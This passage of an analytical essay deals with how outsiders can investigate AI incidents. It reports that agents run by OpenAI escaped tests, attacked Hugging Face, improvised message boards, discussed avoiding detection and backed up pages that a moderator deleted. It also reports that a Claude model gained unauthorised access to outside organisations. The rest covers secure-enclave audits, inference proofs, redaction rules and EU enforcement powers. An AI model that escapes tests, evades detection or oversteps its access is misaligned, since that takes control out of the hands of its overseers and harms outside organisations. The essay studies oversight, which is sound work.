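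The collective had no access to OpenAI, so it inferred who ran the agents from good circumstantial evidence. About half of the agents' names referred to OpenAI, server logs pointed to computers the company sometimes uses, and people connected with it had visited the wiki. OpenAI then confirmed the incident. But the collective couldn't see the agents' private reasoning or establish how OpenAI had trained them. Volunteers soon found more sites where agents had apparently gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

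Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported that OpenAI had said nothing about the wiki for weeks. Four people told them that some OpenAI investigators had wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. It added that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident.

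That is a fair description of the scope OpenAI had chosen, but the scope was flawed because it excluded the question of a wider pattern. OpenAI researchers had told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising several kinds of message boards since at least May. The investigators recorded this in a footnote but couldn't pursue it. Messages on the wiki also discussed how to avoid detection, and when a human moderator began deleting pages, agents made backups. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people may therefore hold only for the July attack.

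The collective controlled its own publication as well. OpenAI asked to see its report in advance, and the authors and Reuters declined.

### Whether the investigation was independent

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) collected the main criticisms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal shared the worry about METR's dependence on companies for access. He wanted dozens of people with no relationship to OpenAI to investigate, with as much time and access as they needed. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope".

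Wijk and colleagues were more favourable, writing that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". They praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data on request. They stood by their conclusions, but admitted that concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

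The criticism of the scope seems right. OpenAI chose the investigators, the dates and most of the limits, and the wiki soon showed that those limits excluded something important. Wildeford's comparison to destroyed wreckage is somewhat overstated, because OpenAI locked the research model away without deleting it, and someone could still run it in a secure setting.

There is less evidence that OpenAI distorted the findings. The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI let them quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They published much that was embarrassing to OpenAI, including the number of agents that joined the attack while recognising that it was out of bounds. Still, their admission is a reason to put less weight on the report's tone and emphasis, such as its praise for OpenAI, than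 on its counts and quotations.

The terms also fit badly with the label "independent", which OpenAI used too. A company that advertises an independent review gets some of the public trust that a wider inquiry would have earned. Readers could judge this only because the investigators had obtained, and perhaps insisted on, the right to publish the terms.

### The comparison with air accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, investigates air crashes. According to the encyclopedia article *National Transportation Safety Board*, the agency decides which airlines and manufacturers can take part and supervises those that do. They may send only people with relevant technical expertise, and the law bars lawyers and insurance investigators from representing them. The agency can also subpoena records and witnesses, decides how far back to look, and publishes its own findings.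 In the OpenAI investigation, by contrast, the company admitted the investigators, set the period they examined, and could redact the report.

An air-accident investigator could have demanded the May records as soon as an OpenAI researcher mentioned earlier message boards. Aviation also has formal systems for reporting near misses, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to as a source of data on root causes and recurring patterns. The May and June alerts would have been obvious things to report in such a system.

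Air-accident investigators also depend on companies, because nobody knows an aircraft as well as its manufacturer. The research institute RAND warned that the resulting conflicts of interest could sometimes threaten the integrity of an investigation, and recommended using independent experts more. Legal powers such as a subpoena wouldn't have reduced the volume of transcripts either, and three people with the same six days would still have needed AI to read them.

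Two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI have called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, Common Dreams reported. The agency would need computing power and specialist staff as well as authority.

### METR's proposals for future investigations

METR published its own proposals in late July, just before agreeing terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises them. Under the proposals, companies would systematically log incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. They would try to establish what caused the behaviour, which parts of training reinforced it, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

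| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing; OpenAI ran its own |
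| For the deepest inquiries, experiments that remove part of the training data to see its effect | Nothing |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR accepts that a narrower first inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner, and the OpenAI investigation did that, taking four weeks from agreement to publication. A full inquiry into causes would need the main model and its training data, and experiments with that data could be expensive because they involve retraining models.

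Under the proposals, a company that invites investigators would still risk a damaging report that a competitor could avoid by keeping quiet about a similar incident. This incentive troubled Wijk and colleagues. Cotra told Axios that the solution is "rules of the road" enforced uniformly and fairly. If every developer had to admit investigators after a serious incident, METR would have less reason to worry that a harsh report might prevent the next investigation.

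## Giving access while protecting secrets, security and privacy

Even if the law required every developer to admit investigators after a serious incident, developers would object to some of the investigators' requests. Deep access may leak trade secrets, help someone steal a model's weights, reveal users' data or spread dangerous knowledge. These dangers are real, but they come from particular forms of access, so a developer can often remove them by changing who sees the material or where they see it.

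### What each objection rules out

A rival would gain most from learning about a model's architecture, training methods and data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a new method is very valuable while only one company has it. Secrets can also leak indirectly. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could infer details of the architecture from output probabilities, and that one who assesses several companies could unintentionally pass know-how between them.

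This is a good reason not to publish such details or show them to somebody who also works for a rival. It is a much weaker reason to deny an assessor more queries, a version of the model without safety training, or the records of an incident. It applies only to information that competitors could use, not to training data that a company keeps private for fear of copyright claims.

The theft objection is strongest for a model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the product and can train away its safeguards. That rules out sending the weights to an assessor's own computers, especially if she works for a small organisation with weaker security than the developer's. She could still study them on the developer's premises or through an interface. But Charnock and colleagues point out that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of a model, perhaps even its weights,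 so the developer also has reason to limit how much of this data leaves its systems.

Privacy matters most for conversation logs and for training data from a company's other services, such as Facebook posts in Meta's case. Data protection law may forbid the company to share these. Tests with invented prompts don't involve users, though. For logs, the developer can count events on its own computers and give the assessor only the totals, as long as no group is small enough for its total to identify someone.

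Dangerous knowledge includes test transcripts that describe specific pathogens, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and much of what a model without safeguards will write. A malicious evaluator could use such a model to help carry out a cyberattack. There is a strong case for giving this material only to a few screened people and keeping it out of public reports. But refusing access to all outsiders would leave the developer as the only judge of how dangerous the model is without safeguards.

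### The assessor's own secrets

Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who sees them can train the model to pass. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in reply to 20% of a regulator's 500 prompts. If the developer sees 400 of those prompts and trains the model to refuse them, the measured rate falls to 4%, even though the model is as dangerous as before on every other prompt. Some test questions, such as those about cyberattacks, would also be harmful if they leaked.

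Bucknall and colleagues call this combination a mutual privacy problem, which exists when each side needs some of what the other wants to hide. The assessor may need training data that the developer wants to hide. The developer wants assurance that the assessor is staying within agreed limits and handling secrets carefully, but the easiest way to get it is to watch the assessor work, which reveals the test questions the assessor wants to hide.

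Assessors usually query closed models through an interface that the developer runs, so the developer could record everything they type. This is why the creators of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private one. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain their prompts. Bucknall and colleagues couldn't tell whether such promises covered outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify them.

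An episode from November 2026 suggests that caution is sensible. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the security firm Dragos found months of prompt theft at companies that run AI models for customers. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many such companies, dropped three of them. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it also withdrew its "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints (points of access to a model), some of them only as a precaution. This doesn't show that a frontier developer broke a promise to an evaluator, but even a company that intends to keep its promise may have an intruder in its systems.

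One objection to assessors keeping their tests secret from developers is that developers know their models best and could help with the testing. After an early outside audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead share more information about the model, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows. That seems the better arrangement for the test questions, though an assessor could publish them once she has stopped using them. There is less reason to hide the general method.

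### Supervised work on site

The simplest way to protect a developer's secrets is to have the assessor work at the company, on a device it monitors, with an account that opens only the files she needs and expires on an agreed date. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing two practices from company mergers. A "clean room" is an isolated room or computer system for studying sensitive files. A "clean team" consists of people who may see those files but stay out of any decision where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Developers could also divide the work among several auditors so that none sees everything.

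The assessor sees only what the company agrees to show her, and the company may see nearly everything she does. She therefore has to trust that the files are genuine and that nobody is copying her tests. The company relies on her discretion, backed by a confidentiality agreement. On-site work suits models of any size, as METR's work at Anthropic shows, and its main expense is people's time. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that a deeper one lasting several months costs $1 million or more.

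### Research interfaces

A research interface lets an assessor study a model's internals remotely while the weights stay on the developer's server. She might send 500 prompts and ask for the activations at one layer, and the server would run the model and return them. She could also send her own training examples, have the server train a copy of the model on them, and then query the copy.

Limiting the volume of data an assessor receives can make it harder to steal the model. A model with 400 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 800 gigabytes. If each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, and the assessor uses 500 prompts averaging 200 tokens, the activations at one layer come to 2 gigabytes, far too little to contain the whole model. The developer could send even less data by running the assessor's probe on its own server and returning only the scores.

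But the developer can see the assessor's requests, and one proposed design requires it to read and approve all of her code. She must also trust that the numbers are genuine and come from the right model. The method has no obvious limit on model size, since the developer already has the computers to run its own model, but Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack experienced staff with the time to set up the safeguards.

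### Secure hardware

Some processors can create an enclave, a sealed area whose memory stays encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a statement of which software is running inside (attestation), and outsiders can check the signature. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to test a model without the tester or the model's provider seeing the other's secrets.

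Schnabl and colleagues demonstrated this on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU). Using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU thus made the work about 22 times as expensive, and the enclave slightly more than doubled the cost again. They expect that a version for GPUs with secure features could cut the overhead to about five times. Compression is a separate problem, because results for the compressed model may not fully apply to the original. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the original 58.9%.

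Larger trials have barely started. Brundage and colleagues mention one by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute using Nvidia's H100 GPUs, but it involved only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Both sides must trust the chip's maker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that this means trusting its keys, its firmware and its resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encryption to stop attackers with physical access to the machine, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its H100 protection. If the developer owns the machine, the regulator would be wise to insist on keeping it in a neutral building.

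### A secret test on a secret model

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a model gives working instructions for cyberattacks. It has 1,000 secret prompts and a program to score the replies. The developer won't release the weights. Following Schnabl and colleagues' design, they could proceed like this:

1. They agree on the enclave's software, which is public. Both can check that it outputs only a count from 0 to 1,000 and three fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the model, the prompts and the scoring program. Changing any of these would change its fingerprint.
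2. The enclave starts and creates an encryption key. Both parties check the chip's signed statement that the agreed software is running.
3. The developer encrypts the weights with that key and sends them. The regulator does the same with its prompts and scoring program.
4. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the model on each prompt and counts the replies that contain working instructions.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties the count to the fingerprints. The statement goes into a public log, and the enclave shuts down without storing anything.

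| Party | What it puts in | What it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Encrypted prompts and scoring program | The count and the signed statement |
| Developer | Encrypted weights | The count and the signed statement |
| Owner of the machine | The computer | Encrypted data it can't read |
| Chip maker | The signing key inside the chip | Nothing |
| Public | Nothing | The count and the signed statement |

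In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon both made the chip and owned the machine, so everyone had to trust Amazon in both roles.

If the count is 12, the result supports this claim:

> The model with fingerprint A gave working instructions in reply to 12 of the 1,000 prompts with fingerprint B, according to the scoring program with fingerprint C.

The claim holds only if the hardware and software worked as intended. It doesn't establish that the prompts were well chosen, that the scoring was right or that customers use model A.

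A count from 0 to 1,000 carries at most about ten bits of information, so even a scoring program written to steal the weights could leak almost none of them through the result. The developer learns equally little about the prompts from one run. But if it could repeatedly submit slightly different models, it could learn which changes lower the count, so the regulator should limit the number of attempts.

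Because of this protection, the regulator can't read the 12 replies and doesn't know how serious they were. The enclave could encrypt the replies so that only the regulator could read them, but they would contain far more than ten bits of information, and the developer would have to accept the risk of releasing it.

At 500 tokens per prompt, the prototype would take about 75 hours and cost about $29. Cost is therefore not an obstacle for a small model, but the method is unproven on a frontier model.

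### Proof of which model answered

The regulator still needs to know that customers get the model it tested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might, intentionally or not, serve a smaller model or a modified version under the advertised name.

*API-TAIL* (2026) presents an inexpensive statistical test for whether a provider has secretly substituted another model, using only the text of the replies. On 26 honest services running one of two open models, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider secretly used another model for 10% of replies, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. However, calculating how typical a reply is of a model normally requires the model itself, so a regulator would need the developer's help to test a closed model.

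A cryptographic proof can give much stronger evidence. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. For each reply, the provider can then calculate a proof that the committed model produced it from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without the weights. A "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the fact that they produced the reply.

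Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system of this kind that the company built with academic and industry partners. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 handles about 110 tokens per second. A proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. The overhead was 72 to 94 times normal operation.

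Proving which model produced a reply is too expensive to do for every reply, but not for spot checks. If a provider secretly uses another model for 10% of replies and the regulator demands proofs for 30 chosen at random, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) that at least one of the 30 came from the substitute model. This works only if the provider doesn't know in advance which replies the regulator will choose.

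Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*, a paper on a rival system, that by default FlashProve checks only one token per proof and doesn't check the random choices a model makes when it writes. FlashProve also works on a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and that version's preferred next word differed from the 16-bit original's at 7–9% of positions. The proofs would cover customers' replies only if the provider served them that version.

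Solberg's own system covers the whole reply, including those random choices. It works on models with about 30 billion parameters, takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs about 6 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now it suits open models.

Song's system leaves the provider's normal software unchanged and checks a random sample of the calculations. Its commitment also covers instructions to the model that are hidden from testers and customers. With the default settings, however, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

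*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another design, which takes much less time than an older system that needed 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. However, each proof includes some of the model's weights.

These proofs protect the developer's secrets much better than the assessor's. The provider runs the model and reads every prompt, so a regulator that relied on proofs alone would reveal its secret questions to the provider. Computing directly on encrypted data could hide the prompts, but according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), it adds significant overhead. For now, a regulator could sensibly run the secret test in an enclave and then require proofs for ordinary replies, using the same model fingerprint in both.

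### What these methods cannot do

Enclaves and proofs work only for questions fixed in advance. Investigators could not have used an enclave to run the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, because each step depended on what they had just read.

A proof also cannot show that records are complete. A developer can publish the fingerprint of a log, and outsiders can later confirm that nobody has altered the log since. But the fingerprint cannot reveal an incident that staff never entered, or a second log that the company never mentioned. Proofs about training have the same limit. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes such proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but even a perfect proof that one training run followed the rules would not reveal another run that the company kept secret.

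Assessors need other ways to look for omissions. Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for the developer's computing power to see whether any went to undisclosed models, drawing random samples from logs, comparing private documents with public ones, and protecting or even paying whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

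A genuine count from an enclave can also still mislead if the model recognised the test.

### Rules for redaction

For investigations that depend on people reading secret material, much of the protection has to come at the end, when the developer asks to remove parts of the report. The negotiations over METR's and others' reports showed how much can depend on those cuts. Brundage and colleagues recommend a redacted version for the public, a full one for the company's board and in some cases regulators, and quick independent mediation of disputes over access. They don't set deadlines for redactions. Workable rules might look like this, with the exact periods open to argument:

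- **Deadline.** The developer has ten working days from receiving the draft to request cuts. After that the assessor may publish. The developer can point out factual errors in the same period, but the assessor decides whether to change the text.
- **Reasons.** Each request identifies a passage, the harm that publishing it would cause, and one of four grounds: trade secrets, security, privacy or dangerous knowledge. Embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit don't count.
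- **Visible cuts.** The public version marks every cut and its ground, and says whether a conclusion depends on the missing material.
- **Appeal.** If the assessor objects, a neutral reviewer reads the full passage and decides within ten working days. The reviewer looks for the smallest sufficient cut, such as replacing an exact figure with a range. The rest of the report comes out on time.
- **Expiry.** Cuts to protect trade secrets end after a year unless the developer shows that the material is still valuable. Personal data and instructions for causing harm can stay secret indefinitely.
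- **Emergencies.** If the assessor finds an immediate danger, she can tell the responsible authority at once, without waiting for the developer's comments.

The expiry rule follows from the developers' own argument. If algorithms improve at the estimated rate Bucknall and colleagues cite, an advantage in training methods should lose much of its value within a year or two. Under these rules, Anthropic could still have withheld the evidence behind METR's estimate of the company's research speed, but it would have had to justify each omission to someone else, and do so again a year later.

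Finding the neutral reviewer may be the hardest part. Bucknall and colleagues propose a similar role, an intermediary who sees everything during an evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. They expect political difficulty because developers would have to give up some control, and they note that the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased. The intermediary would also need enough technical knowledge to distinguish real trade secrets from information that is merely embarrassing.

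## Legal powers to obtain access

A neutral reviewer can settle a dispute over redactions only if both sides must accept the decision. So far, developers have given most assessors access by agreement, and they can refuse the next request. A law can let an authority order access without the developer's agreement, but the laws that apply to AI differ greatly in what an authority can order.

### Six powers compared

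Suppose an authority hears that a developer's agents have escaped from a test. If it demands documents, it will get the incident report and test results if it knows to ask for them. Testing the model shows what it can do now, but not what happened during the escape. Officials who inspect the company's offices and records may find a log that nobody had mentioned, and staff can explain why they let the test continue after an alert. These powers protect people only if the authority can also order the developer to fix the fault or withdraw the model. If it can publish its findings, customers, courts and other developers can act on them too.

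The table shows which of these powers each law creates. It leaves out the general investigative powers that prosecutors and city agencies in the United States already have.

| Power | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | EU AI Act, systems built on a developer's own model | EU Digital Services Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | New York City Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
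| Demand documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Set reports only | Set reports only | Public audit summary only |
| Test the system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | The employer's auditor does |
| Inspect premises | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes | No | No | No |
| Question staff | No | Yes, during inspections | Yes | No, but protects whistleblowers | No | No |
| Order changes | Yes, including withdrawal | Yes, including withdrawal | Yes | No | No | No |
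| Publish findings | No stated duty | Decisions against companies | Decisions against companies | Anonymised yearly summary | Yearly report | Audit summary |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same for most breaches | 6% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1,500 per violation |

### The AI Act and general-purpose models

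The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company is based elsewhere, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, as Kierans and colleagues explain.

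The AI Office can start by requesting documents. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they leave out.

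Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by raising an alert.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights and source code, the computers that host it, and the ability to change its state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. These rules go much further than the wording of Article 92, which mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means" and could have meant little more than black-box testing. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations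 and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of its tests, as far as necessary to keep them confidential. This addresses the risk that a developer will read an assessor's secret questions, though the Commission would still have to trust that the developer had switched off all logging.

If the Commission wants outside help, it appoints the experts itself. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The company under examination can object to an expert but can't choose one. This selection process is far closer to Gujarat's new system than to Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture. It may make the best-qualified people awkward to appoint, because many evaluators who know frontier models well have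 recently worked with a company that builds them. The rules don't require the Commission to reject everyone with such ties.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can then ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are worded as requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores one. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

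*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The same limit applies whether the company broke a safety rule, refused access or gave misleading answers, so a company gains little by blocking an investigation to hide a breach. Before it is fined, the company has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years to act. Each new step in its investigation restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time spent in court.

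### Premises, staff and source code

Articles 91 to 93 don't let officials enter a building or question an engineer. The EU added those powers in July 2026, but only for AI systems (products such as chatbots) that were developed by the same company as their model or are part of a very large online platform. The new articles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), let AI Office officials enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations, with help from the police if someone obstructs them. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the measures aren't arbitrary or excessive, but can't decide whether the inspection is necessary.

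The AI Office can also order a company to preserve data and documents. Such an order might have been useful at OpenAI, where the agents' earliest messages seemed to disappear when staff switched to a fresh copy of the software service. Companies that resist can face penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. When the AI Office finds a breach, it must publish the decision and name the company.

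However, officials can enter only premises in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in the United States. An inspector in Dublin could read anything the staff there can access, but an engineer in San Francisco who had dismissed an alert could decline to talk. The new powers also exist to enforce duties concerning the product, so a suspected fault in the underlying model would normally fall under Articles 91 to 93 instead.

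National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act for most other high-risk systems, such as a city's tool for choosing which welfare claims to investigate. Article 74 of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives them full access to the developer's documentation and to its training, validation and test data. An authority with this power could have demanded the material that the journalists in Rotterdam had to obtain partly through freedom-of-information requests.

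Source code is harder to get, because an authority must need it to judge whether the system complies and must already have found that tests and documents weren't enough. In *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), the industry group DigitalEurope asked the EU to remove the source-code provisions. The July 2026 amendments kept them and gave the AI Office the same power.

These conditions seem reasonable for code, which often explains less than people expect. X's published code left out the numbers that determine how posts rank. In a machine-learned system, the weights matter more than the program that runs them, and Article 74 doesn't mention weights. An authority might get them under its power to test, or by arguing that they count as documentation, but a developer could dispute both readings.

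Article 78 allows authorities to ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and requires them to protect it against intruders and delete it once they no longer need it. They must also keep trade secrets and source code confidential, with exceptions such as criminal proceedings. The Commission's outside experts have the same duty.

### The Code of Practice on outside evaluation

The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but not to involve outsiders. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fills some of this gap. Companies may sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done so.

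Signatories commit to testing a model themselves before release and to having qualified independent evaluators test it too. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. They can also skip it if they looked early for suitable evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

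After release, signatories must give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, including its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as leaving users' data alone, and they can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days.

These terms are better on publication than those OpenAI gave its outside investigators, but weaker on selection, because the developer still decides who is qualified. A developer could also misuse the exception for similar models by comparing each version only with the previous one. Ten small improvements could then produce a much more capable model with no outside testing since the first version.

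### How the EU has used its powers

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information by 21 September. The Commission asked how developers protect their models, allow outside testing and monitor use after release. The news agency Agence Europe reported that more than 30 companies received requests.

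OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Both companies had publicly called for outside scrutiny only weeks earlier, so the shortfall is some evidence that goodwill doesn't get a regulator everything it needs.

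*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, so it had not yet used its power to test either company's models.

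The AI Office also depends on companies to report their own incidents, and a duty to report achieves little unless somebody notices when a report is missing. Soares writes that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to report that its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its powers took effect. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks to examine one question at Anthropic. The unit could run about 14 such studies at once if it did nothing else, but it also has to deal with dozens of other companies. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reported a similar figure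 for the whole office's work on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU aimed to have extra evaluation capacity working by 2027.

Outsiders can help by supplying information. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how companies that build products on someone else's model can complain that its developer has broken the rules. These companies are well placed to notice when a model doesn't match its documentation, but many depend on the developer they would be complaining about.

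### Whether the AI Act reaches internal testing

The planned investigations may depend on whether an exemption applies. Under Article 2, the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and about 95% of those agents ran on an unreleased research model.

The argument for applying the exemption is that the AI Act is product law. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is built around concepts such as placing a product on the market, and that using its powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". On this reading, a company that never sells a model has no product for the EU to regulate. Constantin reports that lawyers quoted in the October coverage also thought the exemption put testing out of reach.

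The Commission replies that the duties for systemic-risk models apply "across the entire lifecycle", starting with the main training run. The Act gives this some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The Act also calls for developers to evaluate these models before release. If the exemption covered everything before release, no regulator could check that evaluation until the model was on sale.

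The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Hugging Face's systems were real, but OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside the laboratory, so this exclusion may not apply.

The Commission may do better to rely on models already on sale. OpenAI has duties for those whatever happens in its laboratory, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the plans said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Timing is a further difficulty because the attack came in July, before the Commission could fine anyone, although the underlying duties had applied to new models since August 2025.

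No court has ruled on these questions, which matter most for models that developers use only internally. The Act treats a system as put into service if a company supplies it for its own use in the EU. A developer might therefore fall under the Act if its European staff used an unreleased system, but might not if it kept the system in California. If the exemption is as wide as some lawyers think, a developer could keep its most capable model out of reach of the EU's strongest powers by never selling it.

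Even a clear victory for the Commission might not prevent the next incident. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He wants regulators to specify what they could require, such as disconnecting a model from the internet until the developer has fixed the problem.

### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

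Of the laws in the table, only the Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right to a company's internal data. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is based, often Ireland. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data safe and promise to publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern risks to society in the EU, such as effects on elections or fundamental rights, or what the platform does about them.

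If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to meet the request. This route opened only in October 2025. A separate rule gives researchers, including those at non-profits, access to data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and their view counts.

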